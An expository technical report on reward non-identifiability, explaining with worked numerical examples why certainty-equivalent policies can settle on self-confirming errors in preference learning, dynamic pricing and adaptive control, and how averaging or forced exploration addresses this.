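# Reward non-identifiability and the limits of certainty-equivalent preference learning

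## Learning what someone wants when the data fit several answers

Reward learning uses machine learning to infer what a person wants from their choices, their demonstrations of a task, or their comparisons between two outcomes. It produces a reward function, which gives outcomes or actions a numerical score, and a planning algorithm then searches for behaviour that scores well. Engineers use these methods because it is hard to write a reward function by hand that reliably produces the right behaviour in a real task. Economists have long worked on the same problem, estimating buyers' preferences from their purchases, and control engineers face a similar problem when they steer a machine whose workings they only partly know.

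With all of them, several reward functions often fit the evidence equally well, and sometimes no amount of further evidence would distinguish between the candidates. The system still has to act. It can treat one candidate as the truth, average over the candidates, or try to learn more, and these choices can lead to very different behaviour.

### Policies, returns and identifiability

A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, the action to take or the probability of each action. The return is the sum of the rewards a policy collects over time, usually with later rewards discounted. At a discount factor of 0.9 per step, for example, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. Because the environment and the policy may involve chance, planners use the expected return, which is the average over possible outcomes. The optimal policy for a reward function has the highest expected return.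 Regret is the value lost, in one decision or summed over time, compared with a policy chosen with knowledge of the truth.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes identification as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that would look the same to an observer. Non-identifiability means that two or more rewards (or models) predict exactly the same data, so no amount of that data can separate them. The feasible set is the set of all reward functions that fit the available data equally well.

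Non-identifiability differs from having too little data, because more data of the same kind does not resolve it. Suppose someone chooses between tea and coffee each morning, and the choices follow the standard Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing x over y is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))), where r is the reward. If the reward for tea is 1 higher than for coffee, the person picks tea about 73 percent of the time. Ten mornings are too few to estimate this gap well, since seven teas out of ten would be unsurprising with a gap of 0 or a gap of 2. Ten thousand mornings are enough to estimate it closely. But the probabilities depend only on the gap, so rewards of 1 for tea and 0 for coffee cannot be distinguished from rewards of 101 and 100, however many mornings are observed.

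How much of the reward remains undetermined depends on what the modeller assumes about the chooser. Bradley-Terry fixes the amount of noise in the choices, so only the overall level of the rewards is undetermined. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets the noise vary as well, which leaves the scale undetermined too, because multiplying the rewards and the noise by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged. More comparisons do not help, but asking how likely a single answer is to clear a fixed threshold of quality does. The paper proves that two such thresholds are enough to recover both the average reward and the noise.

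If we assume less about how people choose, their choices leave the reward almost entirely undetermined. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of a choice as the difference in reward multiplied by how much attention the person pays, plus a default leaning for that particular pair. Any reward function can then fit the data perfectly, even one that ranks coffee above tea for our tea drinker, because whatever the attention levels, we can set the default leanings to make up the rest. The proof relies on giving every pair its own unrestricted leaning. A researcher might be able to rule out some rewards by limiting the leanings, but the grounds for those limits have to come from outside the comparisons.

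Demonstrations have the same problem. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an expert who keeps returning to one state, which leads at random to itself or to one of two others. Perhaps the expert values that state, or returns to it only for the chance of reaching one of the other two. At least three quite different rewards therefore explain the same behaviour.

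Putting prior probabilities on the candidates makes the uncertainty explicit but doesn't remove it. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two rewards after seeing the data equal the odds before, times the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two rewards. If both rewards predict the same data, that ratio is always 1, so the odds never change. If the modeller sets them at 60 to 40, they will still be 60 to 40 after a million observations.

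In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) catalogue what many kinds of evidence leave unknown about a reward, even with infinite data. They also stress that identifying a unique reward is often unnecessary. For example, adding 100 to the value of both drinks doesn't change which one to serve. Ambiguity is harmless for a given decision if any two rewards that the data cannot separate lead to the same action.

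### Three policies for one decision

Suppose the data have narrowed what a person wants to two reward functions, r1 with probability 0.6 and r2 with probability 0.4, and the system must take one of three actions.

| Action | Pays under r1 (0.6) | Pays under r2 (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 3.2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A certainty-equivalent policy picks one estimate and acts as if it were true. It is also called "plug-in" or, in research on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), "greedy". Here the natural estimate is r1, the more probable reward. Action A is best under r1, so the policy takes A and loses 2 on average. The estimate is sensible, but the policy does not account for the 40 percent chance that r1 is wrong, in which case A is a disaster.

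A mean-reward policy maximises the average of the candidate rewards, weighted by their probability, and ignores what may still be learned. It takes C and gets 4. (A planner who distrusts the probabilities and looks for the best worst case over the feasible set would take C too, since A can pay −20 and B can pay 0.)

An adaptive policy evaluates an action partly by the information it will provide for later decisions. Suppose the system can ask the person which reward is the true one, and asking subtracts 1 from the reward it receives. Once it has the answer, it takes A for 10 or B for 8, so its expected reward is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, or 8.2 after the deduction. That is more than double the 4 that C offers, and asking would still be better than taking C for any deduction below 5.2.

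All of that gain comes from the answer being informative. If the person's reply is the same under r1 and r2, or is as likely to be wrong as right, the system loses 1 by asking, learns nothing, and takes C for a total of 3, when taking C straight away would have yielded 4. If the reply is right 80 percent of the time under either reward, asking and then following the answer yields 4.76 after subtracting that 1, which is better than taking C straight away. If it is right 70 percent of the time, the best the system can do after asking is 3.4. The break-even point is about 76 percent.

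The system can also learn by acting, if the same decision recurs and it observes the reward from each action it takes. A mean-reward policy takes C every round and, because C yields 4 under both rewards, never learns which reward is correct. The difference between r1 and r2 is then an invisible difference, meaning one that does not show in the data the current policy generates. This differs from non-identifiability because other actions would expose the difference at once. Trying B once reveals the correct reward, since B yields 0 under one and 8 under the other, and its expected reward is only 0.8 lower than C's. Over two rounds, taking B and then the best action under the revealed reward yields 12.4 in expectation, while taking C twice yields 8.

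The certainty-equivalent policy does surprisingly well in this version. It chooses A, which gives a reward of 10 or −20, and either result reveals which reward function is correct. Its expected total over two rounds is 7.2, slightly below the 8 from playing C twice, but over three rounds it is 16.4, compared with 12 for C. The mean-reward policy is therefore not always better, because its caution can keep it from gathering evidence. Data have coverage when they include the options that matter for the decision, and here the certainty-equivalent policy happens to provide it.

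Theorists usually define the adaptive policy as a Bayes-optimal policy, meaning the policy with the highest expected return when the unknown problem is drawn from the planner's own probability distribution. *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (2011) notes that finding such a policy is generally intractable, because the planner has to consider every possible future observation and what it would do after each, and that the policy may not be optimal for the true problem. In the one-off example, the adaptive policy gets 9 if r1 is true and 7 if r2 is true, in each case 1 less than the optimal policy for that reward.

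### Why the average reward is enough when nothing more can be learned

For a system that has finished learning, collapsing a set of candidate rewards into one average is exactly right, and a short piece of algebra shows why.

Fix a policy and write d(s, a) for the discounted number of times it expects to take action a in state s. This number depends on the policy and on how the world responds. It does not depend on the reward. The expected return under a reward r is then the sum, over all states and actions, of d(s, a) × r(s, a). That is a linear function of r: double the reward and the return doubles, add two rewards and the returns add. Now take candidates r1, r2 and so on with probabilities p1, p2 and so on. The policy's return averaged over the candidates is

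p1 × Σ d(s, a) r1(s, a) + p2 × Σ d(s, a) r2(s, a) + … = Σ d(s, a) × [p1 r1(s, a) + p2 r2(s, a) + …].

The bracket on the right is the average reward. A policy's average score over all the candidates therefore equals its score on the average candidate, so the same policy maximises both. Ramachandran and Amir proved this for reward learning from demonstrations. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the equivalent result for regret, that the optimal policy for the average reward also has the lowest expected regret. This follows because expected regret is a benchmark minus the policy's average score, and the benchmark, the average return of the policy that is optimal for the true reward, is the same for every policy. In the example the benchmark is 9.2 and the expected regrets are 11.2 for A, 6 for B and 5.2 for C. C's expected regret is also the most that a complete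 answer could be worth.

The most probable reward has no comparable guarantee. Ramachandran and Amir point out that the distribution over rewards in these problems typically has several peaks, so the highest one represents the rest poorly. They also showed that, under certain assumptions, an earlier and widely used algorithm is equivalent to choosing the most probable reward. On randomly generated problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, their averaging method lost substantially less value than that algorithm. The two methods also differ in how they handle a fallible expert, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the mean instead of the peak, but the result is in the direction expected from the algebra.

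In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) also estimate the average reward, but do so by training a model on examples of behaviour for which the true reward is known. Given enough data, a model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average reward among cases that look alike. They prove that acting on these predictions is optimal in the limit, provided the behaviour at deployment comes from the same distribution as in training.

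The algebra needs two conditions. First, the world must respond to the system's actions in the same way under every candidate. If the system is also unsure how its actions work, d(s, a) differs between candidates and can no longer be factored out of the sum. Second, the system must receive no information about which reward is true while it is acting. If it can ask a question and act on the reply, it takes A more often where r1 holds and B more often where r2 holds. Its behaviour then depends on the true reward through the answer, so linearity fails, which is why an adaptive policy can earn 8.2 when the best action for the average reward earns 4.

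### A scale that choices leave open

Suppose we multiply every number in the r2 column by 10. Under r2, the rewards become −200 for action A, 80 for B and 40 for C. A person with this reward would rank the three actions as before and still choose B. If they choose among A, B and C without error, an observer could not detect the change from their choices.

The mean-reward policy does switch from C to B, because B now has an expected value of 32 and C only 18.4. Multiplying r2 by any factor above 1.5 is enough to cause this switch, while a factor below 0.375 switches the policy from C to A. Each of the three actions is therefore the right one for some scale of r2, but error-free choices among them give no information about the scale.

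Rescaling a single reward does not change how it ranks policies, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) accordingly treats scale as a matter of the units in which rewards are expressed. Multiplying both r1 and r2 by 10 also leaves the ranking under their average unchanged. But scaling up one candidate relative to the other gives it more weight in the average, which can change which action ranks highest. Adding a constant to r2 alone would not change the ranking here, since it raises all three actions by the same amount.

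There is also no neutral convention for scaling the rewards. The 2016 paper proposes rescaling each reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, which is a reasonable way to put a single reward in standard form. If we do this here before averaging, r1 becomes 1, 0 and 0.4 for A, B and C, while r2 becomes 0, 1 and about 0.86. The weighted averages are then 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and about 0.58 for C, so the mean-reward policy takes A, which ranked last under the original numbers. Any method that averages over a feasible set has to fix the relative scale of the rewards somehow. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), for instance, works with the centre of the feasible set and rescales the result. Rescaling the finished average doesn't change which action is best, but the probabilities assigned over the set beforehand can,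 because they determine how much each candidate weighs.

Noisy choices can reveal more about the scale of a reward than perfect ones. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free comparisons always leave the positive scale of a reward undetermined, but that comparisons with a known amount of Bradley-Terry noise reveal it. People make more errors when two options are close in value, so the frequency of errors indicates how far apart the values are. If the amount of noise is unknown, the data can't distinguish a person with large stakes and shaky judgment from one with small stakes and steady judgment, so the scale is again undetermined.

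None of this matters if a single action is best under every candidate, because that action is also best under every weighted average of them, whatever the weights and scales. For example, the ambiguity between r2 and ten times r2 is harmless once a system has ruled out r1. It does harm only while r1 is still a candidate, because a different action is best under r1.

### Where certainty equivalence comes from

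The idea of acting on an estimate as if it were the truth began as a theorem about when doing so is optimal. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* credit the term to the economist Herbert Simon, in 1956, and mention a similar result by Henri Theil from 1954. In *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, Theil (1957) considered a planner who acts over several periods and learns more in each. He showed that, under certain conditions, the planner can find the best first action by replacing every uncertain quantity with its mean.

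Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, explain that when the objective is quadratic, the system responds linearly, and the shocks are normally distributed, a planner can solve the problem as if the future were known and then replace each future value in the solution with its best forecast. In the simplest case, the planner chooses a number u to be close to an unknown z by minimising the average of (u − z)². This average equals (u − mean of z)² plus the variance of z. The choice of u does not affect the variance, so more uncertainty about z increases the planner's expected loss, but the best choice is still the mean of z.

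Hansen and Sargent stress that Simon's and Theil's planner has no doubts about the model; only the shocks are unknown. Suppose instead that the planner doesn't know b, the strength of its action u, and wants to keep b × u + c near zero for some known c. The average of (b × u + c)² equals ((mean of b) × u + c)² plus (variance of b) × u². The second term now grows with the size of the action, and a planner who substitutes the mean of b leaves out this term.

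The term has also come to be used more loosely since then. Theil's rule plugs in the mean, but "certainty-equivalent" now describes a policy that plugs in any single estimate, often the most likely one. When only the reward is unknown, plugging in the mean gives the mean-reward policy, which linearity justifies. For other unknowns, even the mean can be a bad substitute. The same lecture notes give a two-action example in which using it leads to nearly three times the lowest possible cost.

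In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described what a controller should do when it must learn about a system while steering it. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov's *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), a good control action under his concept of dual control combines probing, which improves knowledge of the system, with caution, which keeps the system stable in the meantime. Too much of either undermines the other, a tension known in machine learning as exploration versus exploitation.

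*Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information in the Control of Uncertain Systems* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) simulates a two-period system in which only b is unknown to the controller, and estimates each method's average cost from 10,000 runs. In five of the seven settings, the certainty-equivalent controller applied a larger input in the first period than the optimal one, as expected from its missing variance term. In one of these settings, it applied an input of 5.30 when the optimal input was 2.46, and its average cost was 17.18 instead of 12.50.

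Another of their settings is more troubling. The mean of b is zero there, although b itself is almost certainly not. The certainty-equivalent controller treats b as zero, so it does not push, because pushing would take effort and achieve nothing. Without a push, its observations carry no information about b, so its estimate is still zero in the second period and it again does nothing. Its average cost is 24.10, against 17.60 for a controller that makes a first push of 1.67 and uses what it observes. An estimate like this is self-confirming because, although it is wrong, a controller that acts on it sees only data that agree with it.

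### Three questions to ask of each case

A shop that sets prices, an assistant that its user can switch off and a controller in an unfamiliar machine all act while their data still fit several answers. The same three questions apply to each, even though they have little in common as engineering.

As data come in, the certainty-equivalent policy's estimate may approach the truth, and its actions may approach those it would take if it knew the truth. The estimate may also get stuck at a self-confirming error, as in the setting with no push, or settle on one member of the feasible set for reasons unrelated to the person, such as a prior or a convention about scale.

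An adaptive policy that plans well gathers information only as long as the expected benefit outweighs the reward it gives up to get it, so it can rationally stop before identifying the true reward. If no available observation can distinguish the remaining candidates, it has no reason to try to tell them apart, and when the reward is the only unknown, it acts as the mean-reward policy does.

The remaining ambiguity is harmless if one action is best under every reward function that fits the data, because the system can take that action without inquiring further. Otherwise, the choice depends on how much weight each reward function gets, and the data can't determine those weights because they don't distinguish between the functions.

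## A seller who learns buyers' preferences from sales

A shop sells one product and can change its price every period. At price p, it sells a − b × p units on average, with a = 10 and b = 1. Its average revenue is p × (10 − p), which peaks at 25 when the price is 5. Any other price earns (p − 5)² less per period. The shop knows that demand follows a straight line, but it doesn't know a or b, which summarise what its buyers are willing to pay. Its only evidence about a and b comes from sales at the prices it chose.

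### A wrong estimate that every sale confirms

Suppose the shop has settled at a price of 3, where it sells 7 units for revenue of 21. If it believes that a = 14 and b = 7/3, it expects to sell 14 − 7/3 × 3 = 7 units, which matches its actual sales. The best price for any demand line is a / (2b), which for these estimates is again 3, so the shop sees no reason to change its price. Its forecasts of sales and revenue are exactly right, but it earns 4 less each period than it would at the price that is actually best.

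The shop misjudges demand at prices it doesn't charge. At a price of 5, it expects to sell about 2.3 units for revenue of 11.7, but it would actually sell 5 units for revenue of 25. Trying that price would reveal the error, but the shop estimates that the trial would reduce its revenue by 9.3.

Sales at a price of 3 fit every pair of estimates with a − 3b = 7. The best price is 5 under the true pair but 8.5 under another, a = 8.5 and b = 0.5, so the ambiguity can lead the shop to charge the wrong price. Charging a second price for long enough would resolve it, but the shop's own policy keeps the price at 3.

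Every price between 0 and 10 has a self-confirming estimate, not only 3. For the shop to keep charging a price p, its estimates must correctly predict sales at p, so a − b × p = 10 − p, and p must be the best price according to those estimates, so a = 2 × b × p. Substituting the second equation into the first gives b = (10 − p)/p and a = 2 × (10 − p), which are both positive for every p between 0 and 10.

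| Price charged | Units sold | Estimate of a | Estimate of b | Loss per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 18 | 9 | 16 |
| 3 | 7 | 14 | 7/3 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 9 |

Only the estimate at 5 is correct. In game theory, economists call the same pattern a "self-confirming equilibrium". In *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, Esponda and Pouzo (2016) attribute the incorrect beliefs studied in both that literature and the literature on learning by trial to a lack of experimentation.

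### Whether a seller really ends up there

A shop won't necessarily reach one of these resting points. If sales had no randomness, a shop that charged 2 and then 4 would sell 8 and then 6, draw the line through the two points, and charge 5 from then on. Only chance variation in sales can make it settle on the wrong price.

A shop using certainty-equivalent pricing first tries two different prices. It then fits a line to the sales by least squares (choosing the line with the smallest sum of squared errors), charges the price that would be best if that line were correct, and refits after every period. How well it can estimate the slope depends on how spread out its prices have been, measured by the sum of the squared distances between each price and the average price. Suppose it opens with prices of 2 and 4 and then charges 3 forever. The sum is 2 after the second period and still 2 after ten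 million. The later sales give the shop a better estimate of how much it sells at 3, but they don't improve its estimate of the slope, whose standard error stays at about 0.7 if sales vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1.

According to Keskin and Zeevi's *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model* (2014), Anderson and Taylor first proposed the method in 1976 for problems such as finding the drug dose that stabilises a patient's response, and argued from simulations that it would work. In 1982 Lai and Robbins proved that, for some values of the unknown parameters, the settings have a positive probability of converging to the wrong value.

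den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, extend the proof to pricing. With linear demand and normally distributed noise, they show that certainty-equivalent prices have a positive probability of never converging to the best price. What they prove is narrower than it may sound. The argument shows that the shop may charge the highest price it allows itself in every period from the third onwards. They concede that the probability of this could be very small, and that a manager who saw it happen would simply raise the ceiling. Their simulations suggest something worse, namely that prices can also settle strictly inside the allowed range, and that the price they settle on is wrong with probability one. So for a shop stuck at 3, as in the example, the support from this work is simulation and not proof.

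Pricing is also harder than the similar dosing problem. A doctor who wants a response of exactly 7 and observes 7 has found the right dose, even if she is wrong about how the response would change at other doses. Den Boer and Zwart point out that every self-confirming estimate in the dosing problem recommends the correct dose, as long as the limits on the dose don't interfere. The remaining ambiguity is therefore harmless. A shop has no such target, because it doesn't know the highest revenue it could earn. If it earns 21 per period, it may not notice that another price would earn 25.

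### Two demand curves and the price where they cross

*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) proves that a seller can get stuck when its uncertainty is simpler. The seller knows that one of two demand models is true, quotes prices to a stream of customers, and sees only whether each one accepts. It updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and charges whatever price maximises expected revenue from the next customer, so it follows what this report calls a mean-reward policy.

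A version with linear demand shows how the seller can stop learning. Suppose the first model predicts sales of 10 − p at price p, which makes the best price 5, and the second predicts 18 − 3p, which makes it 3. Both models predict sales of 6 at a price of 4, so that price is uninformative about which model is true. If the seller gives the first model a probability of 75 percent, the averaged demand line is 12 − 1.5p, and its best price is 4. The seller charges 4, its probabilities don't change, and so it keeps charging 4. It loses 1 per period if the first model is true and 3 if the second is.

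A seller that begins at even odds can drift into this position. It starts at a price of 3.5, where the models predict sales of 6.5 and 7.5. If the first model is true, the evidence tends to raise its probability, which moves the price towards 4. But the difference between the two predictions is 2 × |4 − p|, so sales become less informative as the price nears 4. An unusual run of sales may carry the probability past 75 percent, which moves the price above 4, and further evidence then tends to move it towards 5. In Keskin and Zeevi's summary of the theorem, if exactly one price is uninformative, then under mild conditions the seller's prices converge either to that price or to the truly optimal one, each with positive probability.

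As in the earlier example with three actions, acting on the more probable candidate gives better evidence than averaging over the candidates. A certainty-equivalent seller would charge 5. At that price one model predicts sales of 5 and the other predicts 3, so the seller would soon find out which was right.

### Forcing prices to vary

The shop can solve this by varying its prices, but deciding how much to vary them is difficult. A shop that tests a price of 4 or 6 in a fixed 5 percent of periods will learn its demand line, but it will keep losing revenue on the tests after it has nothing useful left to learn. The tests cost it 0.05 per period on average, or 50,000 over a million periods. Its regret grows in proportion to time, like that of the shop stuck at 3, though much more slowly.

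Den Boer and Zwart propose controlled variance pricing, which changes the certainty-equivalent rule as little as possible. Each period the shop fits its demand line and works out the best price as before. It charges that price unless doing so would bring the variance of all its prices so far below a floor. In that case, it charges the best price outside a "taboo interval" around its average past price. The floor falls over time, so the interval shrinks and the shop can close in on the best price.

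Den Boer and Zwart set the floor in period t at a constant times t^(α − 1), so α controls how fast it falls. They bound the regret after T periods by the sum of two terms, one of order T^α from the forced deviations and one of order T^(1 − α) × log T from errors in the estimates. Raising α increases the first term and reduces the second, so the ideal is α = 1/2. Their general proof needs a slightly larger α, which makes the bound slightly worse than √T. For linear demand with constant noise, they can use 1/2 exactly, and the bound is √T × log T.

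Keskin and Zeevi find that any pricing rule achieves regret of order √T × log T if it meets two conditions. First, the sum of squared distances between the prices and their average must grow at least in proportion to √t. Second, the sum of squared gaps between the price charged and the certainty-equivalent price must grow at most in proportion to √t. Plain certainty equivalence meets the second condition but can fail the first, while testing in a fixed share of periods does the reverse.

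They construct two families of policies that satisfy both. In one, the shop's price in period t must differ from the average of its past prices by at least a constant times t^(−1/4). With a constant of 1, the minimum difference is 0.5 in period 16 and 0.1 in period 10,000. Once the average is close to 5, this forced deviation costs about 1/√t in period t, or roughly 200 over 10,000 periods. In the other family, the shop fixes two test prices in advance and uses each about √t times in the first t periods. With test prices of 4 and 6, this also costs 200 over 10,000 periods, compared with 40,000 for staying at 3.

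Broder and Rusmevichientong had proposed a related schedule in 2012. Their seller divides time into cycles of increasing length, charges fixed test prices at the start of each cycle, and charges the certainty-equivalent price for the rest. This achieves regret of order √T. Den Boer and Zwart object that only the average price converges to the best one under such a schedule, because the seller keeps returning to the test prices, whereas the price itself converges under Den Boer and Zwart's schedule.

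*An Online Learning Approach to Buying and Selling Demand Response* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2017) applies the same approach outside retail, to a company that pays households to use less electricity and sells the saved energy on the wholesale market. The company doesn't know how much households will cut back for a given payment, and the reduction is again a linear function of the payment, plus noise. The policy also has regret of at most order √T × log T, and its payments converge to the best ones.

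### Why learning can't be much cheaper

A cleverer policy couldn't improve much on √T, because some wrong demand lines are hardest to detect at the best price. The true line, 10 − p, and a rival, 10.5 − 1.1p, both predict sales of 5 at a price of 5. If the rival were true, the best price would be about 4.77, and a shop that charged 5 would lose about 0.057 per period.

The shop has to charge a price other than 5 to tell the lines apart, because their predictions at price p differ by 0.1 × |p − 5|. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, a sale at that price shifts the log-odds between the two lines by 0.005 × (p − 5)² on average. The shop also loses (p − 5)² by charging p under the true line, so the evidence it collects is 0.005 times its regret, whatever prices it chooses. To shift the log-odds by 1, which takes even odds to about 2.7 to 1, it must give up 200.

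Over 10,000 periods, the shop can pay about 200 to find out which line is true, or risk losing about 570 if the rival line is true. The same argument works over longer horizons with a rival closer to the truth. If the slopes differ by ε, telling the lines apart costs about 2/ε², and failing to do so costs about 6 × ε² × T over T periods. Setting ε² = 1/√T makes both costs a multiple of √T, so no policy can avoid a loss of that order on both lines.

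Broder and Rusmevichientong used an argument of this kind, with one unknown parameter, to show that regret must grow at least as fast as √T when some price is uninformative. *Logarithmic Regret in Feature-based Dynamic Pricing* (2021) adapts their argument to demand curves that differ in how widely buyers' valuations are spread. Its first theorem, "Learning is costly", bounds the evidence distinguishing two curves by a constant times the regret times the squared difference in their spreads. Keskin and Zeevi prove the √T bound differently, and their proof also covers a seller who knows neither the intercept nor the slope.

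### What the shop has to be ignorant of

A shop that already knows part of its demand line may face no trap. If it knows that b = 1, sales of 7 at a price of 3 imply that a = 10, and sales at any other price would be just as informative. *On Dynamic Pricing with Covariates* (2021) proves that the certainty-equivalent policy needs no experiments when the price coefficient is known, and that its regret grows no faster than roughly the square of log T. If the shop instead knows that a = 10, the only uninformative price is zero. Keskin and Zeevi note that a seller would not want to charge zero, so certainty equivalence is safe in this case too.

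They consider a third kind of partial knowledge more realistic. Banks, for example, often keep the interest rate on a consumer loan fixed for long periods, so they know much more about how customers respond to that rate than to any other. In the example, the shop would know for certain that it sells 7 units at a price of 3, and only the slope would remain unknown. If the best price differs from the familiar one, charging it also gives the shop information about the slope. The shop no longer has to give up revenue to experiment, and the lowest achievable regret falls from order √T to order log T. Over a million periods, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14, though each is multiplied by its own constant.

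A seller using certainty equivalence can still miss this opportunity. A shop that estimates the slope at 7/3 will return to a price of 3, where it learns nothing new. In a simulation by Keskin and Zeevi with a familiar price of 1 and a best price of 1.1, the regret of certainty-equivalent pricing grew linearly, while the regret of a version with forced deviations grew only logarithmically. Keskin and Zeevi (2017) prove in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* that, for a decision maker with a single unknown sensitivity, the estimates converge with positive probability to an uninformative point that can differ from the truth. How much the seller doesn't know therefore matters less than whether its estimates can lead it to a price at which the remaining candidates predict the same demand.

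### When prices move by themselves

The shop so far has had unlimited stock, so the best price is the same every period. With limited stock, the best price depends on how much is left. On the last day of a season, a shop with plenty left should charge 5. A shop with 4 units left should charge 6, which sells 4 on average, and one with 2 left should charge 8. Sales are partly random, so the stock keeps changing and the best price changes with it.

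This movement can break a self-confirming estimate. Suppose the shop believes that a = 14 and b = 7/3 and has 4 units left on the last day. Based on these estimates, it charges about 4.29 and expects to sell the 4 units by closing time. Real demand at that price is 5.7 units a day, so it sells out about 70 percent of the way through the day, earlier than it expected.

In 2015 den Boer and Zwart showed that with finite stock and repeated selling seasons, a slightly modified certainty-equivalent policy does learn, because the best price varies with the remaining stock. Mohammadi (2026), in *Learning to bid and bundle*, describes that result and finds the same effect, and its limits, in a simulated online florist. The florist has 15 bouquets to sell in a season of 20 periods. In each period it chooses its bid for a pay-per-click search advertisement and the discount on a bouquet bought with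 a vase. It doesn't know how strongly clicks respond to its bid or how much its customers will pay, and it considers 125 combinations of possible values for these unknowns.

In a strong market, certainty equivalence was the best of the learning methods. Over 500 seasons it lost $11.4 compared with a seller who knew everything, while a method that explored deliberately lost $25.4. The certainty-equivalent plan switched the bid on and off as stock ran down, so it kept producing informative clicks without the florist paying for experiments. On average across all the markets the florist thought possible, certainty equivalence did worse, losing $74.0 while the exploring method lost $33.6.

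The florist in the strong market never found out exactly which market it was in. Customers would make identical choices in ten of the candidate markets, since in all of them every customer would pay more than the list price. After 500 seasons, the florist still assigned those ten equal probabilities. This ambiguity was harmless because the same plan was best in all ten.

### A shop that stops advertising

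The simulated florist gets stuck when zero is the best bid according to its estimates. It still makes sales, because some visitors arrive without advertising, at a rate it already knows. But with a bid of zero, every candidate for how clicks respond to bids predicts the same number of clicks, so the candidates' probabilities never change. Mohammadi tested this with a florist that initially gave 98 percent probability to clicks being unresponsive to bids, in a market where bidding paid well. The certainty-equivalent policy didn't bid once in 200 runs of 1,000 seasons each. It earned about $465 less per season than an informed seller would have, a shortfall of more than half.

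The deliberate explorer in these experiments uses posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling. It picks a candidate at random, according to the probabilities it currently assigns, and acts as though that candidate were true. Each pick is a plug-in decision, but because the picks vary, the florist sometimes acts on the 2 percent possibility that advertising works. With one pick per season, the first bid should take 50 seasons on average, and it took 50.9 in the simulation. With a new pick in each of the 20 periods, the chance of bidding at least once in a season is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 percent, and the first bid came after 2.9 seasons on average. Total losses over 1,000 seasons were $23,210 with one pick per season and $2,004 with one per period, compared with about $465,000 for certainty equivalence.

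A single bid can end this trap, but the shop with an unknown demand line must keep varying its price if it wants its estimates to keep improving. The starting probabilities also matter a lot, because a florist that gave responsive clicks zero probability would never pick them, however often it sampled.

Varying the price can also corrupt the data. Mohammadi ran a version in which some customers wait when the discount drops below its recent level, hoping that it will recover. The florist records them as lost sales and concludes that its market is weaker than it is. When customers valued a purchase next period at 90 percent of one today, the probability the florist assigned to the true market in one weak-market setting had fallen to about 0.3 after 300 seasons, whichever sampling schedule it used. Holding the discount constant within each season kept that probability at 1.00 but cost 5.9 percent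 of the informed seller's revenue. Because the florist had the wrong model of its customers, more experiments with the discount only produced more misleading records. All the evidence in the study comes from simulation.

### When it is rational to stop experimenting

The two models that cross at a price of 4 also show when an adaptive seller should stop short of the truth. Put 75 percent probability on the first model again. Suppose that the seller can charge only whole-number prices and that sales have no randomness, so one period at any price other than 4 reveals which model is true. (If it could charge 4.01, it would learn the answer for almost nothing.)

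Charging 4 brings in 24 for certain. Charging 5 brings in 25 if the first model is true and 15 if the second is, or 22.5 on average, so testing that price costs 1.5. Afterwards the seller charges the best price for the true model and earns 25 or 27, on average 25.5, which is 1.5 more per period than it would earn at 4. If it discounts each period by a factor of 0.9, those future gains are worth 13.5 today, and it should run the test. With a factor of 0.4 they are worth only 1, so the seller should stay at 4 forever, even though it knows that this may well be the wrong price and how to find out. The break-even factor is 0.5.

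Rothschild pointed out in 1974 that a learner who experiments optimally can still stop learning before reaching the truth. Den Boer and Zwart cite Easley and Kiefer (1988) among studies in which a Bayesian learner's beliefs converge to a limit that may differ from the truth. Unlike such a learner, the certainty-equivalent shop at a price of 3 has never weighed the value of further evidence, but an outsider who saw only a constant price and steady sales couldn't tell the two apart.

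The policies that force prices to vary would keep the impatient seller experimenting. Their guarantees concern total regret over a long horizon, where a loss in the millionth period counts as much as a loss today, so no permanent error is worth accepting on that measure. That is reasonable for a bank that makes hundreds of loan offers a day, but a shop that expects to drop the product next month has much less reason to lose money gathering evidence it will hardly use.

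## A controller that learns the system it is steering

Unlike the shop, which had to find out what its buyers would pay, a controller in an unfamiliar machine already has its goal, written by its designer as a cost function. It lacks a reliable model of how the machine responds to its inputs, so the unknown is the system's dynamics rather than anyone's preferences. This report includes the case because it has the sharpest known test of when ambiguity matters.

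As Annaswamy and Fradkov recount, high-performance aircraft meet a wide range of operating conditions, and an autopilot with fixed settings copes with only a small part of that range. This limitation motivated engineers to build controllers that would adjust their own settings in flight.

### What the data reveal under a fixed rule

The standard problem for studying this is the linear-quadratic regulator. In its simplest form, a number x measures how far the system is from where it should be, such as an aircraft's deviation from its assigned height. The controller applies an input u, and the next deviation is

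x' = a × x + b × u + noise.

The coefficient a is the share of the deviation that persists by itself, and b is the strength of the input. The penalty at each step is q × x² + r × u², so it grows with the size of the deviation x and, if r is above zero, with the size of the input u. The best rule is to make the input a fixed multiple of the deviation, u = K × x, where K is called the gain.

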